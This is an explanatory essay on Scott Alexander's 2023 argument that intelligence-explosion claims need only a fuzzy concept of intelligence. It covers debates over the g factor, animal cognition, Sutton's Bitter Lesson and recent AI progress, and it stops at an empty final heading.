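# Scott Alexander's "We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson"

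## The objection Alexander answered and what he means by a concept

"We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson" is a July 2023 essay by Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In it, he responds to the complaint that people who expect an intelligence explosion (rapid growth in AI ability that comes from AI improving AI) have a mistaken picture of what intelligence is. Alexander disagreed, writing that arguments for an explosion need intelligence only "to exist in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist".

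He made the case in four steps, first illustrating that normal way of existing with ordinary words such as "strength". He then argued that intelligence is a useful concept of this kind when people compare humans with one another or with other animals. Next he turned to AI, where the researchers who treated intelligence as something general had built the best systems. The title's "Bitter Lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 thesis that general methods which exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. Alexander concluded that this was enough to make talk of an explosion coherent. He did not think he had shown that one will happen, and told a reader in the comments that he was offering a "possibility proof rather than a truth proof".

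### The tweet

Alexander was answering a tweet, which he reproduced with the name blurred because he did not want to send a hostile crowd after its author. The tweet claimed that arguments for an intelligence explosion need a Platonic intelligence, a single essence that a machine could acquire more and more of. It said these arguments become "much weaker" when restated in terms of separate cognitive capacities (for example, memory, planning or skill with language). The phrase "much weaker" is preserved in a comment on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong. The commenter thought "slightly weaker" was closer to the truth.

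"Platonic" is used loosely here. Plato held that besides the many beautiful things there is Beauty itself, an abstract, perfect form that those things share in imperfectly. Platonism about intelligence is the view that intelligence is a single real essence that minds have more or less of. A nominalist holds that only particular things exist and that general words are labels people put on groups of them. For a nominalist about intelligence, people and animals do things like playing chess, proving theorems and remembering faces well or badly, and "intelligence" is a convenient name for a pattern in what they do.

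The same LessWrong commenter pointed out that a person can believe intelligence is a thing without believing it is a Platonic form. Suppose mental abilities shared a physical cause, such as some property of neurons that varies from person to person. A nominalist could accept that, because it would be a discovery about brains. Whether intelligence is an essence and whether it has a common cause are therefore separate questions, and the second matters more.

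### What people deny when they say intelligence isn't one thing

The slogan "intelligence isn't one thing" can express several quite different complaints.

People sometimes complain that the word "intelligence" is empty. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a forum post, argues that people speak of a machine's "intelligence advantage" as if the phrase explained the advantage, though it helps nobody predict anything new. Sometimes people accept that the word means something but deny that the abilities it covers are correlated, so that knowing how well a person reasons would tell you little about how well she remembers. And sometimes they mean that no mind is good at everything, because every mind suits some range of tasks and is hopeless outside it.

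None of these implies the others. A decathlon score would have a clear meaning even if performance in the ten events were uncorrelated. Different measures of human strength are correlated, yet no human can lift a truck, and nobody concludes from this that "strong" is meaningless.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, combined two of the complaints in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has many dimensions, and that humans do not have general-purpose minds and AIs won't either. One of his examples was the squirrel, which beats us at one kind of cognition because it remembers where it hid thousands of nuts. The example shows that no mind is best at everything, but it is much weaker evidence that comparison is meaningless, since most people would still call a human smarter than a squirrel and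 could say why. They partly mean that humans have a broader range of abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* illustrates this with a remark by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who described "narrow AI" as performing a specific function at human level or better. Such systems still rank below us on the usual scale because humans can do so many more things.

A more public quarrel began in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, was the guest on The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (2025), dated 15 December. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that we are under an illusion when we think our own intelligence is general. He gave the example of chess, which he said humans are bad at because they lack the memory and speed to search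 the tree of possible moves.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. (This follows in practice from the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem.) But he called an architecture general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said brains are approximate Turing machines, meaning that they approximate an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. He found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess in the first place, along with science and the 747.

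Two months later, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, argued his side more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They distinguish the wide range of tasks an ordinary educated adult can manage from the human capacity to specialise in any task, and they refuse to call either one general. They say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, finite memory, time and attention restrict us to "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

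They seem to be right on the narrow point. A slow laptop also approximates a Turing machine, and that tells us very little about what it will be able to learn this year. Hassabis's remark about the 747 is better evidence, because it concerns things people have actually done in conditions far from those they evolved in. But the exchange is about whether any mind is good at everything, and it doesn't address whether abilities are correlated. LeCun did say that the concept "makes absolutely no sense", which sounds like the charge that it is empty, but his reasons were all about the limits of human ability.

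LeCun's position doesn't weaken Alexander's argument much either, because Alexander had already given up the idea of a mind that is better at everything. He expected AI to become smarter than humans in many ways but perhaps not all, and he noted that "humans aren't even smarter than chimps in every way". Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do and can also fill in the gaps in our skills. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. They have dropped the word "general" but still compare more and less capable minds, and Alexander's argument needs that comparison.

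### Strength without an essence

The essay first discusses words in general. Alexander had worked out its main example five years earlier, in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (2018). "Strength" covers grip strength, arm strength, leg strength and many other quantities that can be measured separately. They are strongly correlated, so people who score high on one tend to score high on the rest. This makes it true and useful to say that Mike Tyson is stronger than an 80-year-old woman. Saying so is shorter than comparing them on a dozen muscle groups, and it doesn't require believing in an essence of strength.

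The theory of meaning behind this comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. In *Words as Hidden Inferences*, he imagines reaching into a sealed barrel and pulling out eleven eggs, all blue, and eight cubes, all red. When he next feels an egg shape, he guesses that it is blue before he looks. Using a general word involves the same kind of guess. For example, someone who sees a stranger carry a piano upstairs and calls him strong is also guessing that the stranger has a strong grip.

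A guess of this kind can be wrong, so the concept needs evidence to support it. In the comments under the 2023 essay, Alexander defended his use of "strength" by noting that he had given numbers for it, such as the correlations between different measures. A word that grouped shoe size, punctuality and blood type would have no such numbers to support it.

The Tyson example is easy, though, for a reason that has little to do with correlation. If we score each person on each kind of strength and Tyson is ahead on every one, he is also ahead on any weighted average with positive weights, so we never need to decide how much grip counts against legs. But a champion rock climber may well have a better grip than Tyson and a weaker punch, and then who is stronger depends on the weights. High correlations make such disputed cases rare but don't eliminate them.

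The disputed cases also collect at the top of the range, which was the main subject of the 2018 essay. In a graph of grip strength against arm strength that Alexander reprinted, the person with the strongest arm does not have the strongest grip. Suppose two measures are normally distributed and have a high correlation of 0.8. Someone three standard deviations above average on one of them, roughly one person in 740, will on average be only 2.4 above on the other, which about one person in 120 exceeds. Alexander saw the same pattern in happiness. Scandinavian countries lead when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries lead on positive emotion, and African countries lead when the question is how meaningful life feels. Which country is happiest therefore has no single answer, though we can still say with confidence that a rich man with a loving family is happier than a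 prisoner in constant pain.

This is a little awkward for a defence of talk about superintelligence, which is at the far end of a range. The chimpanzee comparison helps, because humans outperform chimps by a wide margin on so many tasks that the odd exception doesn't change the judgement that humans are more intelligent. Alexander expected the gap between future AI and humans to feel similar. He may be right, but that is a prediction about AI, and it doesn't follow from any account of how words work.

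### The coma scale

In an older post, Alexander responds to the suspicion that a composite score cannot be real. A reader had compared g, the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among mental tests, to the "hit points" of a game character. One could compute hit points from a patient's vital signs and show that they fall when somebody hits him with a hammer, but would that make them real?

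Alexander answered with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which is more or less a hit-point system that hospitals use every day. A doctor scores the patient's eyes, speech and movement and adds the scores for a total between 3 and 15. For the eyes, the doctor gives four points if they are open, three if they open when someone speaks, two if they open only in response to pain, and one if they never open. The total predicts things doctors care about. In one intensive care unit, about 10 per cent of patients with a score of 11 died, compared with about 66 per cent of those with a score of 3.

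He then imagined two ways the world might be. In one, failing organs cause comas through a single chemical, "comaleukin", and the depth of the coma rises with the amount of it in the blood. In the other there is no such chemical, and comas result from the condition of the heart, brain and liver together. If a score of 10 went with a 15 per cent death rate before anyone had heard of comaleukin, it still does afterwards. In both worlds, comas exist and the scale measures them. Alexander thought the same is true of intelligence, whether it results from one factor or a thousand.

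### Whether this answers the critic

The strength example answers half of the tweeter's objection. It is a sufficient reply if he meant that talk of more and less intelligence makes no sense without an essence. One commenter on the 2023 essay went further, doubting that Platonism was even meaningful and asking why a nominalist could not use g. A nominalist seems able to, since a summary of correlations commits its user only to those correlations. The commenter also asked what g involves beyond the belief that different mental abilities probably have common causes. That belief is a larger commitment than it looks, because correlations can exist without one shared cause, as in the version of the coma story that has no comaleukin.

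The tweeter's better argument is the one readers of the coma post raised, that causes matter as soon as anyone wants to treat a coma. If comaleukin existed, a doctor could filter it from the blood and help every patient, whatever had originally gone wrong. Since it doesn't, she has to treat the heart, the brain or the liver. Two patients with the same score and prognosis might need entirely different treatment.

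An intelligence explosion is closer to treatment than to prognosis, since AI systems would have to raise the abilities of AI systems. If those abilities depend on some common factor, improving it raises them all. If they don't, each has to be improved separately, and the slowest might hold up the rest. Restating the argument in terms of separate capacities therefore makes a difference, but we can't learn how much from an account of fuzzy concepts. The LessWrong commenter who preferred "slightly weaker" accepted the restatement and believed that the argument still holds for a bundle of capacities. That reply addresses the tweeter's actual claim, while Alexander's first step does not.

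A concept may also fit one population and not another. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* describes a "football quotient", a single number that adds up a player's dribbling, shooting and other skills. Two players with the same quotient may be good at different things, and the number may underrate goalkeepers, but it is still a decent guide to who is good at football. On this account, IQ is similar. This opponent of Alexander's therefore fully grants his first step, but objects that human abilities correlate largely because humans share an architecture, which AI systems need not do. Strength has the same limitation. A hydraulic press pushes harder than Mike Tyson but has no grip, and the correlations among human muscles don't help us decide which of the two is stronger.

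## Whether mental abilities go together in people and animals

The second step in Alexander's argument was that mental abilities tend to go together, as different kinds of strength do. His main figure was the 0.72 correlation between maths and verbal scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

Suppose someone scores 2 standard deviations above average in maths, ahead of about 98 per cent of test-takers. The correlation between maths and verbal scores is 0.72, so our best guess for her verbal score is 0.72 × 2, or 1.44 standard deviations above average, ahead of more than 92 per cent. If the scores are normally distributed, about two-thirds of people with her maths score will score between 0.75 and 2.13 standard deviations above average on the verbal section, and only about one in fifty will score below average. Squaring the correlation gives 0.52, so the two sections share about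 52 per cent of their variance, the usual measure of how much people's scores differ. Because the other 48 per cent is not shared, many people can still be much better at one section than the other.

Alexander conceded that test-taking skill, tutoring or a healthier childhood diet might explain part of the correlation. If well-fed children reason and read better, then diet is one of the reasons mental abilities go together, but exam technique could raise both scores without improving any skill besides taking exams. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* adds that both sections are written tests which depend on language, so we should expect them to correlate. This is a fair objection to relying on one pair of tests. Better evidence comes from test batteries that include puzzles, memory tasks and shapes as well as words and sums.

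### The positive manifold and g

People's scores on different mental tests are nearly all positively correlated, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold. In the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, twins and many of their relatives took 42 tests from three separate batteries. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* (2013), by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, reports that all 861 correlations between pairs of these tests were positive. Some such correlations are tiny. Among the 29 subtests of another battery, the Woodcock-Johnson, they ranged from 0.05 to 0.73.

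The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed an explanation at the start of the twentieth century. He thought a pupil's mark in English was the sum of a general factor, which he called g, a factor specific to English, and some noise. Marks in maths had the same general factor and a different specific one. If he was right, marks in English and maths should not correlate among pupils with the same g. This was roughly true in Spearman's data but not in larger data sets. Later psychologists kept g as the largest of several factors and added narrower ones for groups of similar tests.

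Researchers find these factors with factor analysis, a family of methods that summarise many correlated scores with a few underlying variables. Principal component analysis is a closely related method whose arithmetic is easier to follow. As Shalizi (2016) explains in *Factor Models*, it finds the directions in which the data vary most. For test scores, this means finding the weighted sum on which people differ most.

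Take k tests, rescale each to have a variance of 1, and suppose that every pair correlates at r. The total variance is then k. Because the tests are interchangeable, the best weights are equal, and the method requires their squares to add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√k. The variance of the weighted sum has two parts. The tests' own variances contribute k × 1/k, which is 1, and the correlations between them contribute (k − 1)r. The first component's share of the total is therefore

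(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If ten tests all correlate at 0.3, the first principal component accounts for 3.7/10, or 37 per cent, of their variance. Each of the other nine components accounts for 7 per cent, whereas every component would account for 10 per cent if the tests were uncorrelated. The first component is therefore more than five times as large as any other, even though a correlation of 0.3 is modest and any two of the tests share only 9 per cent of their variance.

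### Shalizi's objection

The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks people have read far too much into factors like this one. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), he points out that any set of positively correlated variables must yield a leading factor on which they all load positively. This follows from a theorem about matrices with only positive entries, and it holds whatever the variables measure. When he analysed data on cars, the leading factor rose with price, weight, length, engine size and almost everything else except fuel economy, so it roughly measured a car's size. Nobody would suppose that a hidden size variable causes a car to have both a long wheelbase and a powerful engine.

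A large leading factor isn't impressive on its own either. Shalizi generated a thousand random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no causes behind them. On average, a single factor described 47 per cent of the variance. He put the typical figure for g on real intelligence tests at about a third. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, writing in Cato Unbound (2007), objected that tests can all correlate positively and still need any number of dimensions to describe them.

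In 1914, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested how the correlations could arise without a single cause. Suppose the mind has many small, independent abilities and each test draws on a lot of them. Two tests will then correlate because they draw on some of the same ones. For example, if each test adds up 100 equally important abilities and the two have 30 in common, their correlation is 0.3.

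Shalizi simulated a version of this with 11 tests, 1,000 people and 2,766 uncorrelated abilities. Each test used between 232 and 882 of the abilities, and only three abilities were used in every test. One factor nevertheless accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, and the data passed a standard check for whether a single factor was enough. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new assignments of abilities to tests, one factor accounted for 29 per cent of the variance on average, which is still close to what real tests give.

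Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. For example, a child with a good memory learns words faster, and a large vocabulary then makes new facts easier to remember. The two abilities become correlated even though they started out independent and have no common cause.

### The reply to Shalizi

Shalizi also suggested that tests correlate because psychologists design them to, and throw out those that don't. This is his weakest claim, and *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* answers it well. The designers of the Woodcock-Johnson battery regarded g as a statistical artefact and wanted to measure nine separate abilities, but their subtests all correlated. Louis Thurstone announced in 1938 that he had a test of seven independent abilities, and within a year Spearman and Hans Eysenck had shown that they weren't independent.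 Even the tasks Jean Piaget invented to study how children develop, not to rank them, produced a strong general factor when 150 children took 27 of them.

Dalliard's case against Thomson's model is more mixed. One objection comes from the psychologist Arthur Jensen. Repeating a string of digits forwards and repeating it backwards must draw on many of the same abilities, yet scores on these two tasks correlate less than scores on vocabulary and arranging patterned blocks. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and leave intact another that correlates highly with it in the general population. Jensen compared this to two motors running off one battery. They slow down together as the battery fades, but a fault in one doesn't affect the other. The analogy is good, but it would apply to any influence on the whole brain, including childhood nutrition.

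Training studies are harder to interpret. A 2013 meta-analysis found that working-memory training temporarily improves the trained skills but no others. Dalliard took this as a sign that g is like a central processor that practice doesn't affect. The result counts against a simple form of mutualism, in which gains in one ability should spread to others. But it is consistent with Thomson's theory, because improving a few abilities out of thousands would barely affect any other test.

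Shalizi conceded that a single cause of the correlations remains possible, and that his version of Thomson's model makes g look too strong, since real intelligence tests fail the single-factor check that his simulated ones passed. Dalliard conceded that Thomson's model can explain the correlations as well as a single cause can. But he argued that the concept of g would still hold if the model were true, just as some people are taller than others even though height is only the sum of the lengths of various bones.

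### What Alexander needs

Alexander needs only the correlations for this step because, as with the coma scale, they support the same predictions whatever produced them. In a large British study that Dalliard describes, g measured at age 11 accounted for about 59 per cent of the differences in maths exam results about five years later, and about 18 per cent in art and design. Those figures would be the same under Spearman's theory, Thomson's or mutualism. Shalizi himself conceded that IQ predicts things like college grades, though less well than its enthusiasts say.

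Without a single cause to explain the correlations between mental abilities, it is harder to judge whether they hold in other species. A correlation can change from one population to another. J. P. Guilford found in the 1960s that up to a quarter of the correlations among his tests were indistinguishable from zero. His subjects were mostly university students, who had already been selected for ability, and a 1988 reanalysis that corrected for this found only positive correlations. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart*, a forum post about extreme scores, says that maths and verbal SAT scores may even correlate negatively within one college, because the college admits people with similar totals, so those who did better on one section did worse on the other. If the correlations can vanish or reverse between the general public and a single campus, we can't assume that they carry over to other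 species.

### The chess champion

Alexander also argued that people expect too much of correlations. When they learn that a world chess champion's IQ is high but not extraordinary, they often conclude that intellectual abilities must be poorly correlated.

Suppose that chess skill and IQ correlate at 0.5 (a figure chosen for convenience) and that both are normally distributed. A champion might be 5 standard deviations above average at chess, a level that about one person in 3.5 million reaches. His expected IQ would be 2.5 standard deviations above average, or about 137 on a test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and anything from 125 to 150 would be unremarkable. In a population of 3.5 million, he would be the only player at his level, but more than 20,000 people, including some professors, would have an IQ above his expected score.

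*Why the tails come apart* explains the pattern by counting people. Imagine that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that these are independent. Ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 are 3 above. The most conscientious of the ten will probably be about 1.5 above average on that trait, for a total of 5.5. Among the 500, somebody will probably be about 3 above, for a total of 6. The richest person is therefore likely to come from the larger, slightly less intelligent group, even though each member of the smaller group has the better prospects. (The post calls a correlation of 0.5 an "R-square" and says it accounts for half the variance. It accounts for a quarter.)

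The champion's IQ is evidence for Alexander's view. He was picked out of millions for his chess alone, so if chess were unrelated to other mental abilities, we should expect his IQ to be 100. But Spearman thought abilities are less correlated among very able people. If he was right, a correlation measured in the general public overstates how well one talent predicts another among them.

### Chimps and other animals

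Alexander also applied the word "intelligence" to animals, and ranked humans above chimps even though chimps do better at some tasks. *Smarter than the Average Primate* (2006) reports the primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa's view that chimps may systematically beat humans on certain tests of short-term memory. In *Memory for the Order of Briefly Presented Numerals in Humans as a Function of Practice* (2009), Silberberg and Kearns found that people could match Matsuzawa's best chimp after enough practice.

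The ranking compares species, whereas g describes differences among members of one species. Humans could be better than chimps at nearly every mental ability even if those abilities were uncorrelated among chimps and among humans.

Researchers have looked for a general factor within species, with modest results. Matzel and colleagues (2003), in *Individual Differences in the Expression of a "General" Learning Ability in Mice*, gave mice five learning tasks and found that one factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance. By the formula above, five tasks with an average correlation of only about 0.22 would produce that figure. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-human Animals?*, pooled 555 correlations from animal studies and got an average of 0.185. Animals that do well on one task tend to do slightly better on others, but much less reliably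 than people do.

The pattern looks stronger across species. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence*, compared 62 primate species on how often scientists had reported innovation, tool use, deception and similar behaviour. A single component accounted for about 65 per cent of the variance. Counts of published reports are a rough measure, since nobody gave these species a common test, but they suggest that inventive primate species also tend to be good at learning from others. Evidence of this kind would support Alexander's ranking.

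Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, written three years before Alexander's essay, accepts that humans beat chimps on a wide range of tasks but denies that cleverer individual brains are the main reason. People can learn language, and they are unusually inclined to learn from one another and to cooperate. These traits let each generation build on the last one's knowledge and tools. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn physics as we do, but they had nobody to teach them. On this account, most of the gap between a chimp and a modern engineer developed over thousands of years of culture, long after the two lineages separated.

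Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, provide some support. They gave the same tests to chimps and to children of about two and a half. The children did no better than the chimps on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better on social ones such as learning a solution by watching someone else. This suggests that social learning comes early and may drive much of later mental development. It doesn't rule out an adult human advantage in reasoning, since toddlers still have most of their mental growth ahead of them.

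Alexander must have known this argument. *Limits to Learning* notes that in 2019 he reviewed Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which makes the cultural case at length. The argument also doesn't overturn his ranking. Chimps raised in human homes, surrounded by language and tools, learned a few signs but no science. The ability to absorb a culture is an advantage that belongs to the individual, and it seems natural to count it as part of intelligence.

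Vinding's objections are stronger against Alexander's prediction that the gap between future AI and humans will feel like the one between humans and chimps. He argues that a species can go from no science to some science only once, and that a species that has done so can understand a good deal about minds more capable than its own. He also doubts that humans occupy a narrow band on the scale of ability. In chess, a beginner has a rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2882, and Vinding cites estimates of about 3600 for the best possible machine. The distance from beginner to champion is therefore more than three times the distance from champion to perfect play. Chess may be a poor guide, because even a perfect player can do no better than win, and science has no such obvious ceiling. But if culture produced most of our lead over chimps, we can't infer from the size of that lead how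 much a better brain would achieve by itself.

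## The Bitter Lesson and the success of general learners

Alexander's third step moves from animals to machines. AI researchers have built programs based on different views of what intelligence is, so their history is a kind of test of those views. Alexander relied for that history on Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

### Sutton's four cases

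In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and found that researchers repeatedly made the same mistake. In computer chess, most of them tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible sequences of moves. The losing researchers complained that brute force wasn't a general strategy and wasn't how people played.

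Go followed the same course 20 years later. Researchers first put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge and special features of the game. Programs succeeded when they combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. They used those games to learn a value function, which estimates how good each position is.

In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which learn from recordings how likely various words are to have produced a given series of sounds. These statistical systems won, and deep learning later did better with even less built-in human knowledge.

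Early computer vision programs looked for edges or simple solids such as cylinders. Modern networks learn what to look for, though they keep a little built-in structure. Convolution, for example, applies the same detector to every part of an image, so a network can recognize a cat whether it is in the corner or the middle. Sutton's thesis therefore doesn't require a completely blank learner.

Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. Building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term", which is why researchers keep doing it. Suppose an expert's rules make a chess program play as well as a plain one with 30 times the computing power. If the price of computation halves every two years, the plain program will reach that level in about ten years on the same budget.

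But the program with the rules also runs on faster computers, so falling prices alone don't explain why it loses. Sutton argued that built-in knowledge complicates a program and makes it less able to use extra computation. Researchers also have limited time and become attached to their own approach. The complication seems to matter most. A rule that a bishop is worth three pawns is roughly right, but a program that learns the value of pieces from millions of games can also learn when the rule is wrong.

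### The blob

Alexander also concluded from this history that people who thought of intelligence as something general had overtaken those who thought it was a set of separate abilities. The obvious plan for those who believed in separate abilities was to identify and engineer each one. The others could train one large network, which he called a blob, and let it learn the skills itself. "The bigger the blob and the cleverer the arrangement", he wrote, the better it learns.

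The word "arrangement" implies that human designers still have some work to do, and Sutton agrees on this point. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that his lesson allows for "fancy algorithms" as long as they scale with computation. Inventing a network that learns everything faster therefore follows the lesson, but adding a special component for grammar does not.

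Sutton's essay gives less support to the idea that intelligence is one thing. He thought the contents of minds were "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. On his view, the learning procedure should be simple, but it may produce a tangle of countless parts. Alexander can accept that, since his fuzzy concept of intelligence doesn't specify what is inside the blob.

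### What happened to language processing

Natural language processing, the field that gets computers to work with human language, is perhaps the best example of a blob replacing engineered parts. Specialists used to divide the work into tasks such as translation, summarising, finding a sentence's grammatical structure and deciding whom "she" refers to. Each task had its own data sets and methods. A program that answered questions about a news story might chain together systems for several of these tasks, so an early mistake about grammar could make the final answer wrong.

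In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in the field about what followed. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembered one of the inventors stressing that insight about language had played little part in the design. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still doesn't think the transformer is conceptually the right model for language, but he hadn't realised that a "very conceptually wrong model" could do amazing things with enough data.

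OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared in June 2020, was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor. It had learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and people could teach it a new task in three or four lines of ordinary English. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations, and thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave it logic questions, hoping to show his group that it had merely memorised things, but admitted it was "much more than a party trick".

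ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Researchers are used to a rival finishing their project first, but Thomas McCoy of Yale said ChatGPT did this to "entire types of research".

These recollections don't measure how well the old and new systems performed, but many of the people who gave them had built careers on the specialised methods and had little reason to exaggerate how badly those methods lost. The field hadn't expected it, either. When its members surveyed themselves in the summer of 2022, Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, thought the people who expected scaling to produce general intelligence were "completely crazy".

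Some linguists still think that language models lack something essential. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They compared such a system to a brilliant octopus that learns to imitate people's messages without knowing anything about life on land. Even if they are right, this doesn't undermine Scott Alexander's argument, which is about what systems can do, and the octopus could do the specialists' tasks.

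### From a general method to a general mind

Language supports Alexander's argument better than any of Sutton's four examples. The program that beat Kasparov used search, a very general method, but it could play only chess. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar point about MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Atari games. It was a general framework for training specialised players, because each game needed its own training.

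The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton about this in his September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. Sutton replied that MuZero's designers hadn't tried to make one agent for all the games, but that the idea was general because a person has only one world to live in, and chess and Atari are different states of it. This is a fair defence of the method's potential, but in making it Sutton concedes that MuZero wasn't a general mind.

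Alexander's argument from Sutton's thesis to general intelligence requires that one trained model do well at many tasks, as GPT-3 did, and that skill at one task carry over to others. A phone contains a camera, a calculator and a map, but we don't credit it with a general ability, because improving the camera doesn't improve the map. A large network might similarly hold thousands of separate skills learned from thousands of kinds of text. GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few lines of text counts against this, though not decisively, since the internet has examples of most tasks people would think to try. A more informative test would be to train two models identically, except that one never sees computer code, and compare them on tasks other than coding.

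Sutton is sceptical, telling Patel that "We're not seeing transfer anywhere". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to reduce its errors, finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but nothing in it favours solutions that also work on other problems. Sutton thinks that when models do generalise well, it is because researchers tinkered until they did. Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at basic maths to solving Olympiad problems, which require many different techniques. Sutton answered that nobody knows what was already in the models' training data. He added that if a kind of problem has only one solution, finding it doesn't count as generalising.

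His second answer seems too strict, because it would also imply that a student who understands the only correct method hasn't generalised. His first answer raises a real difficulty with any published test, but it matters much less when a model solves a problem that no human had solved.

### The human-level ceiling

Several commenters on the 2023 essay accepted that scaling had worked but expected it to stall at human level or slightly above, because models that learn from human writing have nobody better to learn from. One said that the training data had already been "mined out". Another asked why there should be superhuman versions of everything, and gave the example of buying a winning lottery ticket. Someone replied that where performance lies on a spectrum, it would be very strange if evolution had happened to stop at the top.

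AI results in mathematics have since tested that ceiling. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. He had proposed that, among points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only very slightly faster than the number of points. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

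Other companies' models have done similar things. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes how the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture, open since 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones.

Nobody had written these proofs down, so the models cannot have copied them. In mathematics, at least, the commenters were wrong about the ceiling. They were right that better data has to come from somewhere, but it need not come from people. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can attempt many problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Go has the same advantage. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, became stronger than AlphaGo, which had started from them. Such a check is harder to find for running a company or comforting a bereaved friend, so a shortage of good data could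 still hold models back in those areas.

### Why Sutton doubts that language models follow his lesson

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that researchers at the leading AI companies routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will automatically benefit from added computation. He adds that they assume language models are. Sutton told Patel that he wasn't so sure, because language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since people wrote the text they learn from. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually.

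By 2026 Sutton had decided that language models were both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. He told Sequoia Capital that they could scale enormously by training on the internet, but that the internet is finite and the world is far bigger. He called synthetic data, or artificially generated training material, "a big mistake" because any simulated world leaves out most of the real one. He also complained that a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, never change while people are using it. His co-founder Khurram Javed mentioned a partial exception, the coding tool Cursor, which updates some models with data from many users at once.

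Patel thought that imitating people could give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that this was possible in principle, but in practice researchers had always become locked into human knowledge. In the follow-up episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel compared human text to the fossil fuels that civilisation had to burn on its way to renewable energy. The recent proofs support Patel's view on this point, since they came from companies that start with language models and then train them further by reinforcement learning.

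Others objected to how Sutton drew his distinctions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, called his position "a form of essentialism", because Sutton denies that language models can do things that people can see them do. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), Karpathy agreed that today's models lack a single clean algorithm of the kind Sutton wants. But he doubted that AlphaZero is a good model for one, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules.

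Sutton's doubts weaken Alexander's argument less than they weaken the common belief that language models simply follow the Bitter Lesson. Sutton cares where a system's knowledge comes from, while Alexander contrasts engineering each skill separately with letting a network find the skills itself. People wrote the internet, but they didn't divide it into lessons on memory, planning and grammar, so a network trained on it still has to find those skills itself.

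### Training on chosen tasks

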